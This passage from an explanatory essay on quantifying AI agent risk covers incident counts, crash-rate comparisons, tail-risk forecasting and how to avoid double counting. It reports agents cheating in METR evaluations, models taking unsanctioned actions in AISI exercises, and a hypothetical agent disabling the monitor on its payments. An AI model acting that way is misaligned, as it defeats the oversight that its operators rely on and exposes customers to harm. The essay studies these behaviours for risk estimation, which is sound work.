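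The same gap affects METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue of 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. METR took 18 from its own evaluations, 24 from public documents and 2 from companies that shared them anonymously. It had found more than 100 cheating solutions in its evaluations but included only those it thought most interesting. Of the 24 public cases, 21 come from Anthropic's documents about its own models. Mythos Preview accounts for 13 of these, Opus 4.7 for 7 and Opus 4.6 for 1. The catalogue doesn't record how much each model was used, and Anthropic chose how many cases to describe for each, so these counts don't show that Mythos Preview misbehaves 13 times as often as Opus 4.6. Counting incidents by company would likewise make developers that disclose more look more dangerous.

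METR does not claim to have measured a rate, and it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or did not disclose. The catalogue does show that certain kinds of behaviour occur, and it can be used to check whether a safeguard would have worked. No agent in the 44 cases effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught them all.

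### Crashes per million miles

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, publishes how many miles its cars drive, a measure of use that the AI incident databases lack. By March 2026 its cars had covered 220.6 million miles without a human driver. They had 0.71 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, 82 per cent fewer than the estimated 3.91 for human drivers in the same areas. Waymo advises readers to compare rates rather than counts, because a growing fleet can have more crashes even if each mile becomes safer.

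Waymo counts each crash once, however many people it injures, and classifies it by the worst injury. The human benchmark counts crashed vehicles, so a collision between two human-driven cars counts twice. This is right because the denominator includes both cars' miles, and counting the collision once would halve the human rate for such crashes.

The risk of a crash per mile depends on where the car is driven. The human benchmark is 7.25 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 2.42 in Los Angeles. Waymo therefore weights the benchmark by the areas where its cars drive, which avoids the software company's error of averaging over its engineers and its office staff. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, also separates crashes into eleven types. In Waymo's latest figures, its cars had 13 injury crashes with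 other vehicles at intersections, compared with the 340 expected at the benchmark rate. For rear-end crashes, they had 73, compared with 139 expected.

These are Waymo's figures about its own product, but they rest on crash reports that American regulators require, and the company publishes the report numbers so that others can repeat the analysis. Regulators estimate that the police never hear of 32 per cent of injury crashes, so Waymo raises the human rate to allow for them, which favours the company. Without that correction the benchmark would be about 2.7 and the reduction would still be large, at about 73 per cent.

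No AI developer publishes anything comparable for its agents, although developers already count tokens and tool calls for billing. Anthropic's figure for its internal monitor, one blocked action in about 47,000, has a denominator, but it counts blocked actions rather than harmful ones.

### Comparing two rates

With events and exposure both recorded, an analyst can use Poisson regression to estimate how the rate differs between models, users or kinds of task. The simplest version for an upgrade is:

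log(expected events) = log(exposure) + a + b × (0 for the old model, 1 for the new)

The analyst fits a and b to the data and fixes the coefficient of log(exposure) at 1, so the equation models the rate of events per unit of exposure. The old model's rate is e^a, and the new model's rate is e^b times that.

Suppose the software company recorded 10 destructive commands in 50,000 tasks with the old model and 20 in 200,000 tasks with the new one. The count has doubled, but the regression gives e^a = 1/5,000 and e^b = 0.5, so the rate has halved. The 95 per cent confidence interval for e^b runs from 0.23 to 1.07, so even with 30 recorded commands, the company cannot quite rule out that the new model is no safer. If the commands come in batches of five, the correct interval is wider, from about 0.09 to 2.7. Analysts account for this with a negative binomial regression, which allows more variation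 in the counts than a Poisson distribution does.

An analyst can add terms for the type of task, so that a shift towards engineering work is not mistaken for a change in the AI model. With many months of data, the analyst can also estimate a coefficient for log(exposure) instead of fixing it at 1, which tests whether events grow in proportion to use.

The precision of a comparison depends mostly on the group with less data. For example, Waymo's cars had 34 airbag crashes in 71.1 million miles. Once the human benchmark covers more than 100 million miles, adding more human driving hardly narrows the confidence interval. A few events are still enough to show a difference when the gap is wide. Waymo's cars have had about three crashes with a serious injury or death, where the benchmark predicts about 50. The interval around three events runs from 0.6 to 8.8, far below 50.

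### When nothing has happened yet

A regression cannot estimate a rate from zero events, but a clean record still limits how high the rate could be. If each of n independent trials has a chance p of producing the event, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)^n. The largest p that a clean record leaves plausible, at 95 per cent confidence, satisfies

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It gives the 3/n used to set how many clean tasks an agent needs before it gets autonomy.

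The five models that took no unsanctioned actions in AISI's exercise had 44 runs between them, so their shared rate could be as high as about 7 per cent of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took unsanctioned actions in one of its 35 runs, or about 3 per cent. The data therefore do not show that the five behaved better than Sol, though they suggest that the five behaved better than Mythos 5, which took unsanctioned actions in 21 per cent of its runs.

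An agent that completes 1,000 test tasks without a destructive command could still have a rate of 3 in 1,000, which would mean 150 such commands in a year of 50,000 tasks. That upper limit of 0.3 per cent assumes the 1,000 tests are independent. If they are 50 different tasks repeated 20 times each, and the agent tends to do the same thing every time, the number of independent trials is closer to 50 and the limit is 6 per cent.

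The rule also gives a check on whether an analyst has kept to one unit. AISI found no harm from its 10 affected runs or its 19 actions. For such small numbers, the exact formula, 1 − 0.05^(1/n), is better than 3/n. It gives an upper limit on the conditional failure probability of 26 per cent per affected run and 15 per cent per action. Multiplying these limits by the 0.08 affected runs and 0.16 actions per run of the exercise gives at most 0.021 and 0.023 harms per run, respectively. Both are close to the 0.025 that the rule of three gives for 122 runs without harm. Combining the 0.16 actions with the limit per affected run gives 0.040, nearly twice the correct 0.021, and the opposite mismatch gives 0.012.

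### Forecasting from small tests

The rule of three uses only the fact that nothing happened, so a developer can learn more by measuring how close each test came to going wrong. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated each question's elicitation probability, which is the chance that it draws out a forbidden answer. A question that the model refuses in one test may still get a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts. Much of the risk comes from the few questions with the highest probabilities, and those top probabilities grow predictably as more questions are asked. If p is the highest probability expected among n questions, −log(−log p) rises roughly linearly with log n. The researchers fitted that line to the ten highest values in a small test and extended it to the number of questions that users will ask.

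They tested this on questions about making dangerous substances, which another model had written. They used 900 questions to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, and 86 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Their forecasts of the chance that at least one answer would be harmful, based on 1,000 test questions, were off by a factor of about 20 on average. These errors would be large in most fields, but an analyst who has only a clean test does not know the order of magnitude at all.

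A risk model needs the expected number of harmful answers, which is the sum of the elicitation probabilities over all the questions, rather than the chance of at least one. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) treats the two as roughly equal in its example of a million questions a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer. The expected number in that example is one a day, but the chance of at least one in a day is 63 per cent.

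Angell and colleagues' main contribution is a way to estimate the elicitation probability from fewer samples. Finding an answer that occurs once in 10,000 attempts would normally take tens of thousands of attempts. They alter the model's internal activity so that it gives harmful answers more often, sample from the altered model, and weight each answer by how much less likely the original model was to give it. If 30 per cent of the altered model's answers are harmful and the original model is 3,000 times less likely to give each of them, the original's rate is 0.3/3,000, or 1 in 10,000. They could estimate rates of that size from 500 samples.

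Their experiments also show how much a result depends on the number of attempts. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, gave a harmful answer to 1.6 per cent of 313 harmful questions when the researchers took its most likely answer to each. When they sampled 10,000 answers per question, 74 per cent of the questions produced at least one harmful answer. Both figures are percentages of questions, not of answers, and the second would keep rising with more attempts. Llama gave harmful answers to fewer questions than Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B at first, but to more of them after 1,000 attempts per question.

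The probability of a harmful answer also depends on how a request is worded. When Angell and colleagues had another model reword each question 25 ways without changing its meaning, that probability often shifted by several orders of magnitude. For one question to Llama-3.1-8B, it rose from about 1 in 8 million with the original wording to 28 per cent with the worst. A company that tests only one wording of each request therefore knows little about how its model will respond to thousands of users who each word it differently.

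Both methods need further work before a company could apply them to agents. Angell and colleagues' method requires access to the model's weights, and they tested it on small models that answered single questions without reasoning first. Jones and colleagues tested misaligned actions only with multiple-choice questions, and their forecasts covered at most 1,000 times as many questions as they tested, while deployed models answer billions. They also assumed that users would ask the same kinds of questions as the testers. A company can come close to meeting this assumption by testing on a sample of last year's tasks, as long as next year's are similar. They may not be similar after an upgrade, because employees give a better model new work that last year's sample doesn't include.

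## Combining frequency and probability without double counting

When a company replaces its AI model with a better one, its staff give the agent more tasks, trust it with more important ones and monitor fewer of them. The model's error rate also changes. The basic equation, frequency times conditional failure probability, can account for all of these changes, as long as each is counted only once.

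With c for the capability of the model in use, the full equation is:

harms per year(c) = tasks(c) × high-stakes share(c) × harmful-action probability(c) × conditional failure probability(c)

The product of the first three terms is the initiating-event frequency. The high-stakes share is the fraction of tasks in which a mistake could do serious harm, and the harmful-action probability here covers only those tasks. Every term is a function of c because an upgrade can change any of them, so all four values have to describe the same model. For example, the new model's task count can't be combined with the old model's failure probability.

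The terms fit together because each is a ratio, and its denominator is the numerator of the term before:

harms = tasks × (high-stakes tasks ÷ tasks) × (harmful actions ÷ high-stakes tasks) × (harms ÷ harmful actions)

Everything on the right cancels except harms, which gives the analyst a check on any risk calculation. If a numerator and the next denominator are counts of different things, or if a factor does not fit in the chain, something has been left out or counted twice. Mixed units, such as a rate per task multiplied by a number of hours, fail the same check.

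### An upgrade at a bank

Suppose an online bank gives an AI agent 1 million tasks a year (all numbers here are invented). The agent can move customers' money in 2 per cent of them, and it makes a wrong payment in one out of every 1,000 of these high-stakes tasks. Nobody watches 20 per cent of the high-stakes tasks, and in those the bank's automatic limits fail to stop or reverse a wrong payment half the time. An employee watches the other 80 per cent, where the limits and the employee together fail 5 per cent of the time. The conditional failure probability, given a wrong payment, is therefore 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.05, or 0.14.

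The bank then buys a better model, and its use of the agent changes.

| | Old model | New model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks per year | 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 | × 3 |
| High-stakes share | 2% | 3% | × 1.5 |
| Harmful actions per high-stakes task | 0.001 | 0.0005 | × 0.5 |
| Initiating events per year | 20 | 45 | × 2.25 |
| Unattended share of high-stakes tasks | 20% | 40% | × 2 |
| Conditional failure probability | 0.14 | 0.23 | × 1.64 |
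| Harms per year | 2.8 | 10.35 | × 3.7 |

The new model has half the error rate, but customers lose money 3.7 times as often. Heavier use, higher-stakes tasks and weaker supervision together multiply the frequency of losses by 7.4 (3 × 1.5 × 1.64), and the lower error rate only halves that. An analyst who considered only the error rate would have expected losses to fall to 1.4 a year.

To hold harm at 2.8 a year, the error rate would have to fall by the full factor of 7.4, from one in 1,000 high-stakes tasks to about one in 7,400. If the bank kept the unattended share at 20 per cent, one in 4,500 would be enough. The bank could also accept the new model's error rate of one in 2,000 and supervise more tasks instead. The conditional failure probability would then have to be 2.8 ÷ 45, or 0.062, so the bank could leave only 2.7 per cent of high-stakes tasks unattended.

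With an employee watching every high-stakes task, the calculation gives 2.25 harms a year, slightly fewer than before the upgrade. But the bank would have to watch 90,000 tasks a year, up from 16,000. Unless it hired many more people, its employees would probably miss more than they used to, and the 5 per cent figure would no longer hold.

Unattended tasks account for 9 of the 10.35 harms, so the bank should first check the 50 per cent failure rate for safeguards on those tasks. If the true rate is 60 per cent, the total rises to 12.15. If safeguards on attended tasks fail 6 per cent of the time instead of 5, the total rises only to about 10.6.

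### Unattended work counted twice

The calculation already accounts for the doubling in the share of work that runs unattended, which raised the conditional failure probability from 0.14 to 0.23. If the bank's analyst also doubled the frequency, reasoning that twice as many things will go wrong, the estimate would count the change twice and come to 20.7 harms a year. The 45 harmful actions come from a rate measured over all high-stakes tasks, attended or not, so they need no adjustment for the unattended share. The extra doubling would also cancel the whole benefit of the better model, because 20.7 is exactly what the bank would expect if the new model erred as often as the old one.

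Autonomy can still belong in both terms, because an agent that runs longer has more chances to make a wrong payment. Suppose the bank's records show that 30 of the 45 wrong payments came from unattended tasks, although those are only 40 per cent of the high-stakes tasks. The bank should then expect 30 × 0.5 + 15 × 0.05 = 15.75 harms a year. This is well above 10.35 without any double counting, because the first calculation used the same error rate for all tasks, whereas in the records unattended tasks go wrong three times as often as attended ones.

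The weights in the conditional failure probability are therefore shares of harmful actions. The share of tasks that run unattended only approximates these weights, and does so poorly if autonomy also raises the error rate. The bank can avoid this problem by writing separate equations for attended and unattended tasks, each with its own error rate and failure probability, and adding the results.

The bank could make a similar mistake when it puts a money value on harm. The share of tasks that are high-stakes has risen by half, which has also raised the average amount at risk per task by about half. An analyst who multiplies by both the larger share and the larger average counts the shift twice and gets an estimate equivalent to 15.5 harms. The average should cover only high-stakes tasks, and it should rise only if those tasks now involve larger sums.

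### Attempts and successes

Cybersecurity analysts have a standard method for keeping frequency separate from probability, called Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR). Jackson and colleagues consider it the most mature attempt to bring insurance-style calculation to cyber risk. Its terms, defined in The Open Group's *Risk Taxonomy (O-RT), Version 3.0.1*, closely match those of the full equation.

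| FAIR term | Meaning | Bank's new model |
|---|---|---|
| Contact frequency | How often a threat comes into contact with something valuable | 90,000 high-stakes tasks a year |
| Probability of action | Chance that the threat acts once in contact | 0.0005 |
| Threat event frequency | How often the threat acts | 45 a year |
| Vulnerability | Chance that a threat event becomes a loss event | 0.23 |
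| Loss event frequency | How often the threat does harm | 10.35 a year |

A threat event and a loss event differ only in whether the action succeeds. A hacker's failed attack on a web server is a threat event. The threat need not be malicious. In the Open Group's other example, a technician trips over a power cord, and the trip becomes a loss event only if the cord comes out.

An analyst who ignores this difference can count the safeguards twice. In the industry that criminals attack 40 times a year with a 5 per cent success rate, a list of known breaches would show two events a year, and these are already loss events. Multiplying them by 5 per cent again gives 0.1 breaches a year, a twentieth of the true figure. The error is larger for better-defended targets, and a 1 per cent success rate would make the estimate a hundred times too low. The AI Incident Database is harder to use because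 its editors collect both harms and near misses. No single failure probability suits such a mixture, so the analyst has to sort the cases first.

Depending on their data, analysts using FAIR can estimate threat event frequency directly or estimate contact frequency and the probability of action separately. This leaves room for the same mistake one step earlier. If the 40 attacks come from security logs, the criminals have already decided to act, so applying a probability of action would count that decision twice.

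The Open Group also gives two alternative ways to estimate vulnerability. An analyst can divide the number of loss events by the number of threat events, or compare the attackers' capability with the strength of the defences. An observed success rate of 5 per cent already reflects the attackers' skill, so adjusting it for skill counts that skill twice.

AI makes the second method harder to apply, because FAIR measures both attacker capability and control strength as percentiles of the attacker population. Suppose a login check stops the weakest 80 per cent of attackers, and AI then improves all attackers so that it stops only 60 per cent. An analyst can record this as stronger attackers on the old scale or as a weaker check on the new one, and vulnerability is 40 per cent either way. An analyst who does both counts the improvement twice and gets 60 per cent, if attackers are spread evenly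 along the scale.

Better AI can still raise both of FAIR's main terms without double counting. According to The Open Group, a person is more likely to attack if the expected effort is low, so a tool that saves effort raises the threat event frequency (volume uplift). The same tool may also make the attacker more skilled, which raises vulnerability (efficacy uplift).

FAIR fits accidents caused by AI agents less well than it fits attacks. It explains why a threat acts by the value of the target, the effort and the risk of getting caught, none of which explains why the bank's agent pays the wrong customer. Jackson and colleagues similarly criticise cybersecurity frameworks such as FAIR for not accounting for AI systems as autonomous threats. The arithmetic still works for agents, as the table shows, but the bank has to measure the probability of action.

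FAIR's term "secondary loss event frequency" can also mislead. It means the chance that a first loss leads to a second, as when customers sue a payment company after a breach. The Open Group explains that it is a percentage despite its name. An analyst who reads 0.3 as three lawsuits every ten years, when it means a lawsuit after 30 per cent of breaches, will get the wrong lawsuit rate unless the company averages one breach a year.

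### Figures that already include AI

An uplift factor is meaningful only relative to its baseline. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine models of cyberattacks built for SaferAI. The baseline is an attacker with little or no AI, and its values come from threat intelligence, past cases and expert review.

Applying an uplift measured relative to no AI to a figure that already includes AI's effect counts that effect twice. Suppose criminals without AI would make 40 attacks a year, last year's model tripled that to 120, and experts judge that the new model multiplies attacks by six relative to no AI. The new estimate is 40 × 6 = 240, not the 720 an analyst would get by multiplying last year's 120 by six.

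The overlap is often partial, which makes it harder to notice. Suppose AI triples the number of attacks a criminal carries out, and half of criminals already use it. If the industry's logs contain 80 attacks, 20 came from criminals without AI and 60 from those with it. If the rest take up AI next year, the total will be 120, so the right multiplier for the logs is 1.5. Applying the full threefold increase would give 240. As more criminals use AI, recent attack data become less useful as a baseline, and the analyst has to either rely on older data, from a time when other conditions also differed, or estimate how many attackers already use AI.

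Double counting can also make a risk look too small. The bank's 0.0005 is the new model's error rate, so it already reflects the improvement. If a manager read that the new model errs half as often and halved the rate again, they would expect 5.2 harms a year.

### Where the initiating event ends

An analyst has to decide when something has started to go wrong. At the software company, the agent issues ten destructive commands a year, the engineer approves one in ten, and the backup fails one time in twenty. The initiating event could be either the issue of a command or the engineer's approval of it.

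If the initiating event is the issue of a command, it happens ten times a year and both safeguards still apply, so the expected number of permanent losses is 10 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.05 a year. If the initiating event is the engineer's approval of a command, it happens once a year and only the backup still applies, which gives 1 × 0.05 = 0.05. Either definition works if the analyst uses it throughout. Starting with ten commands and applying only the backup leaves out the engineer's check and gives 0.5, which is ten times too high. Starting with one approved command and applying both safeguards counts the engineer's check twice and gives 0.005, which is ten times too low.

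The boundary is most likely to move when different people supply the frequency and the probability. AISI's attack rate for GPT-6 Astra counts actions that no classifier had screened, so the failure probability used with it has to include the classifiers. If the rate came from a developer's log of actions taken with the classifiers running, the failure probability would have to leave them out. Someone who receives only a number of "attempted attacks" can't tell whether it was counted before or after screening.

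Nuclear analysts face the same choice with a reactor's service water, the system that carries heat away from the plant's equipment. Some plants have a normal system and an emergency one that starts if the normal one fails. *Support System Initiating Events* (2008), a guide from the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) and the NRC, describes two definitions of the initiating event. One is the failure of the normal system, which shuts the reactor down. The other is the loss of all cooling to the safety equipment, which also requires the emergency system to fail. EPRI recommends the first. The emergency system then appears only among the protections, so its failure is not also counted in the frequency.

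Counting rules can move the boundary unintentionally. EPRI describes analysts who gave credit for the repair of failed equipment when the people who collected the failure data had already left out the failures that staff could repair, so each repair reduced the estimate twice. In another case, records of equipment failures included maintenance outages, although the models already had a separate allowance for equipment out of service, which made the estimate too high. The bank would make the same error if its tests of safeguards on attended tasks included the hours when the payment monitor was down and it then added a term for that downtime.

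EPRI also warns against correcting only half of a ratio. Analysts had removed failures that seemed irrelevant to their own plant from a database, but its software did not remove the corresponding entries from the denominator, so the resulting rates were too low. The software company could make the same mistake with its ten destructive commands in 50,000 tasks. Suppose four of them came from a faulty tool that the company has since withdrawn, and 20,000 of the tasks used that tool. Six commands in 50,000 tasks would be a rate of one in 8,300, but the correct rate is six in 30,000, or one in 5,000, the same as before the tool was withdrawn.

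### Events that disable their own safeguards

Some initiating events also disable the protections that should deal with them. Reactor analysts call these support-system initiating events. EPRI defines one as a failure that challenges a safety function, leads to a reactor shutdown, and disables a system that would normally help bring the plant to a safe state. The loss of an electrical supply line or of cooling water can do all three. If a failure shuts the reactor down but leaves the safety systems untouched, analysts group it with ordinary shutdowns.

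The probability that a safety system fails depends on which initiating event has happened. An analyst who multiplies the frequency of all shutdowns by the average failure probability of the safety systems will miss the cases in which the shutdown and the loss of those systems share a cause. EPRI prefers to place the detailed model of the lost system directly inside the model of the plant's response. When the initiating event is the loss of a power line, every pump that depends on that line then counts as failed.

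An AI agent could cause an event of this kind by switching off the monitor that checks its payments. Suppose 5 of the bank's 45 harmful actions also disable the safeguards, and the safeguards fail with the usual probability of 0.23 for the other 40. The bank should treat the five as a separate initiating event with a conditional failure probability of 1, and expect 5 + 40 × 0.23, or 14.2 harms. Using 0.23 for all 45 gives 10.35, which is too low. METR's catalogue contains no case of an agent effectively disabling a monitor, so these events may be rare today, but a few would be enough to change the bank's total.

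Separating the five makes a new kind of double counting possible. An analyst who adds 5 harms for the disabled monitor but leaves those actions among the 45 gets 15.35 harms. Reviewers of reactor models found a similar mistake. When one failure knocked out several systems, each of which could shut down the reactor, some analysts had included the failure in more than one initiating event. EPRI tells analysts to define each event narrowly enough that every failure belongs to only one event.

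The calculation also has to account for how long a safeguard is out of action. In a cooling system with a running pump and a spare, the running pump can fail at any time in the year, but the system fails only if the spare also fails before the first pump is repaired. EPRI suggests a repair time of 24 hours. If each pump fails once in ten years of running, the system fails 0.1 × 0.1 × (1 ÷ 365) times a year, or about once in 36,500 years. Multiplying the two yearly rates alone would wrongly give 0.01, or once a century, and the units would be per year squared instead of per year. In the full equation, only the number of tasks is a yearly quantity.

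The same reasoning applies to a monitor that breaks down by chance. If the bank's monitor is out for five days a year, on average about 0.6 of the 45 harmful actions will happen on those days (45 × 5 ÷ 365). This assumes that outages and harmful actions are unrelated, which would be wrong if busy days both overload the monitor and bring the agent more work.

When one power line fails and shuts down a reactor, the failure may be a sign that similar lines are about to fail for the same reason. EPRI found no consensus among nuclear analysts on how to include this possibility in their models. A bank whose two monitors run on the same AI model faces the same question after the agent has got past one of them.

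### Checking the total against the record

Comparing an estimate with experience can reveal double counting that a review of the formulas missed. EPRI's guide makes this comparison for reactors. In about 2,000 years of American reactor operation, an event with a true frequency of once in 200 years should have happened about ten times. If it has never happened, the model that produced that frequency is almost certainly wrong. Estimates of failures with a shared cause had often been higher than the observed rates, partly because analysts used old data. When researchers replaced the data in one example of a cooling system, the estimated frequency fell from about once in 300 years to once in 1,270 years.

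Errors can also cancel each other out and go unnoticed. EPRI reports that some older models used a formula that could not give more than one failure a year. Correcting the formula in one model tripled the frequency of the initiating event. The analysts then recalculated the pump failure rate from recorded failures, and the final frequency was 7 per cent below the original. The original frequency had looked reasonable because the two errors nearly cancelled out, but it would have misled anyone who used the model to judge a change to the pumps alone.

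Murray and colleagues see the possibility of checking predictions against outcomes as a reason to put numbers on AI risk. If a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and actual damage hardly changes, someone can find out why. The bank could run this check within a year. If its analyst's forecast of 20.7 harms were right and the harms were independent, the chance of recording ten or fewer would be below 1 per cent. If the bank counted harmful actions as well as harms, it could also tell which term was wrong.

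The check fails for the rarest events. EPRI estimates that American reactor experience can't confirm or refute a frequency below about one event in 2,000 years. For a catastrophe that AI has never caused, an error of a factor of two or even a hundred would not show up in the record, so the analyst can find it only by checking the terms one by one.

### Averaging over capability

An analyst who forecasts next year's risk doesn't know how capable the next model will be. Suppose two outcomes are equally likely. With a weaker model, the bank would have 10 initiating events a year, and its safeguards would fail 2 per cent of the time. With a stronger model, it would have 100 events, and its safeguards would fail 20 per cent of the time, because people use the stronger model more and supervise it less.

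| | Initiating events per year | Conditional failure probability | Harms per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model | 10 | 0.02 | 0.2 |
| Stronger model | 100 | 0.2 | 20 |
| Average | 55 | 0.11 | 10.1 |

The expected number of harms is 10.1, the average of the last column. Averaging the frequency and the probability first, and then multiplying, gives 55 × 0.11, or 6.05, which is 40 per cent too low even though both averages are correct.

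Multiplying the average frequency by the average probability treats the two as unrelated. It gives the same answer as assuming that all four combinations are equally likely, with 0.2, 2, 2 and 20 harms a year. But no model would produce 100 events with safeguards that fail 2 per cent of the time, or 10 events with safeguards that fail 20 per cent of the time. These two impossible cases get half the weight, and the worst case gets a quarter when it should get half.

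The missing amount is the covariance, which measures how far two quantities rise and fall together:

average of (frequency × probability) = average frequency × average probability + covariance

To calculate the covariance, the analyst takes each outcome's distance from the two averages, multiplies the distances and averages the results. For the weaker model this is (10 − 55) × (0.02 − 0.11), or 4.05, and for the stronger one it is 45 × 0.09, also 4.05. Adding 4.05 to 6.05 gives 10.1. The rule follows directly: fix capability, multiply the terms, then average over capability. In symbols, with P(c) for the chance that the model has capability c:

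expected harms per year = sum over c of P(c) × frequency(c) × failure probability(c)

The size of the error depends on how much the terms vary. If the bank were equally likely to end up with the old or the new model from the earlier example, the correct average would be 6.6 harms a year, while multiplying the averages would give 6.0. This 9 per cent error is small compared with the other uncertainties. The error becomes serious when the possible models differ widely, as they do in forecasts several years ahead.

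Multiplying the averages can also overestimate harm. Suppose the bank would protect itself better against the stronger model, so that its safeguards would fail in 2 per cent of 100 events a year with that model and in 20 per cent of 10 events a year with the weaker one. It would expect 2 harms a year with either model, but multiplying the averages would give 6.05, about three times the correct figure. An analyst therefore can't correct for the covariance by always adding a safety margin.

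Factors other than capability can also change both the frequency and the probability. In the weeks before deadlines, the software company's agent issues more destructive commands and the engineer misses a larger share of them, even though the model and its capability stay the same. The analyst therefore has to hold the time of year fixed too, multiplying frequency by probability separately for the busy weeks and the quiet weeks before averaging.

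Murray and colleagues follow the same order in SaferAI's nine cyberattack models. Every factor refers to the same benchmark score, and the simulation multiplies the factors before it averages the results. It does this separately for each expert before pooling the experts' results, which matters because an expert who expects many attacks may also expect more of them to succeed. They found that the number of attackers, the attempts each makes, the chance of success and the damage per attack all contributed to the rise in harm across their scenarios, but they advise against using the exact numbers for decisions yet.

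Other methods make it harder to keep frequency and probability connected. The Open Group's standard, for example, assumes that FAIR's risk factors are independent, which is the assumption that gave 6.05. An analyst can still use FAIR by running it once for each level of capability and then averaging the results.

Although the correct average is 10.1 harms a year, the chance of a harm-free year is about 41 per cent. This is because there is an even chance that the bank gets the weaker model, which would cause an average of only 0.2 harms a year and usually none. Using the average alone would put the chance of a harm-free year at about one in 24,000. A bank that has a harm-free year should not conclude that its estimate for the stronger model was too high.

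## When harm does not grow in step with use

Multiplying the frequency of initiating events by the conditional probability of failure implies that twice as many events cause twice as much harm. This is true only if safeguards work equally well however often they are used. If someone repairs a safeguard after its first failure, heavy use causes less harm than the multiplication predicts. Harm can also be much greater than predicted, as when a team of reviewers with fixed hours gets more work than it can read.

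### Low-demand and high-demand operation

Under IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, a safeguard is in low-demand mode if demands on it come no more than once a year, as with a car's airbag, and in high-demand mode if they come more often. A third mode, continuous operation, covers equipment that keeps a process safe as part of its normal running. Lundteigen and Rausand give railway signals as an example of this mode in *Demand Modes and Performance Measures for Reliability*.

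The modes need different measures of reliability. A broken airbag does no harm until the car crashes, and the fault can stay hidden for years. The analyst therefore uses the basic product, multiplying the number of crashes a year by the average probability that the airbag is broken when a crash happens. In high-demand mode, a demand follows a fault almost at once, so the analyst needs to know how often the safeguard breaks. Lundteigen and Rausand give this frequency as an upper limit on the frequency of harm, and the calculation does not include the number of demands.

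### A fault that waits for a demand

The software company's backup fails one time in twenty. Suppose this is because it breaks unnoticed once in ten years on average, and the company tests it once a year. A fault then lasts half a year on average before a test finds it, so the backup is broken about 5 per cent of the time.

The engineer approves one destructive command a year, and the basic product gives 0.05 permanent losses a year. If she approved ten, it would give 0.5. But the backup breaks only 0.1 times a year. If the company repairs it after the first loss, each fault can cause only one loss, so the company can't lose data more than 0.1 times a year on average.

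The exact figure depends on how many faults meet a demand before the next test. Let r be the fault rate, d the number of demands a year and T the time between tests in years. If a fault appears when a time s remains until the next test, the chance that at least one demand arrives first is 1 − e^(−ds). A rare fault is equally likely to appear at any point between two tests, so the analyst averages this chance over all values of s from 0 to T:

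(1/T) × ∫ (1 − e^(−ds)) ds = 1 − (1 − e^(−dT))/(dT)

Multiplying by the fault rate gives the harm rate:

harm rate = r(1 − (1 − e^(−dT))/(dT))

For the backup, r is 0.1 and T is 1. With ten demands a year, the part in the outer brackets is 0.9, so the company should expect 0.09 losses a year.

| Demands per year | Losses per year, basic product | Losses per year, formula | Failure probability per demand |
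|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.0048 | 0.048 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.037 | 0.037 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.057 | 0.028 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.090 | 0.009 |
| 100 | 5 | 0.099 | 0.001 |

The formula gives nearly the same answer as the basic product when demands are rare, but the harm rate levels off at the fault rate as demands become frequent. The basic equation still works if the analyst recalculates the conditional failure probability for each level of use, as in the last column. *Demand rate and risk reduction for safety instrumented systems* derives a failure probability that depends on the demand rate in this way, for systems in which each demand also serves as a test.

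The formula slightly overstates the harm because it ignores the time the safeguard spends broken or under repair, when it cannot break again. Tveit (2015), in *Safety Instrumented Systems operated in the Intermediate Demand Mode*, simulated a safeguard with one fault and ten tests a year and found 0.36 harms a year at 10 demands and 0.89 at 100, compared with 0.37 and 0.90 from the formula.

Tveit finds it unclear why the standard draws its line at one demand a year, and Lundteigen and Rausand also question it. The formula does not justify that line, but it does support a second condition in the 1998 edition of IEC 61508, which limited low-demand safeguards to two demands per test. Electropedia's definition of *mode of operation (SIL)* still includes this condition. At two demands per test, the basic product equals the fault rate. Above that, it predicts more harms than faults, which is impossible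 if each fault does harm only once.

Testing more often lowers the harm rate much only if tests are more frequent than demands. With ten demands a year, testing the backup every week instead of every year would cut the expected losses from 0.09 to 0.009. With 1,000 demands a year, weekly tests would leave them at about 0.095, because a demand would nearly always occur before the next test could reveal the fault.

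Frequent tests can be impractical for physical equipment. Lundteigen, Håbrekke and Lee (2025), in *How to manage safety instrumented functions (SIFs) classified as high-demand mode*, analyzed a gas-flare system with a target of at most one accident in 10,000 years. Using the failure probability per demand, they found that its pressure-relief system would need about 4 tests a year if it faced two demands and 36 if it faced twenty. They call such frequent testing unrealistic, partly because it would wear out the equipment, and recommend giving some credit for demands the system handled successfully. Testing does not wear out software, so a company can test an AI monitor every hour by sending it a harmless imitation of a forbidden command.

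### Faults that nobody repairs

The harm rate levels off only because someone repairs the safeguard after its first failure. If the company doesn't notice the first loss, or notices it but doesn't look for the cause, every later demand also causes a loss until the next test. The backup is then broken 5 per cent of the time however often the company needs it, so ten demands a year cause about 0.5 losses, the same as multiplying the two numbers. If the company never tests the backup either, the expected losses per year grow as the backup ages. By the tenth year, the backup is more likely broken than not, and expected losses reach about six a year.

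Some harms are much easier to notice than others. A missing database causes complaints within minutes, but an agent that sends customers' records to the wrong address may cause none. The filter that should have stopped it can then stay broken for months.

Slow repairs have a similar effect. Tveit simulated the same safeguard for a plant that shuts down during repairs and for one that keeps running. Repairs took just under two days on average.

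| Demands per year | Harms per year, plant stops during repairs | Harms per year, plant keeps running |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.36 | 0.39 |
| 100 | 0.89 | 1.37 |
| 1,000 | 0.99 | 6.0 |
| 10,000 | 0.99 | 51 |

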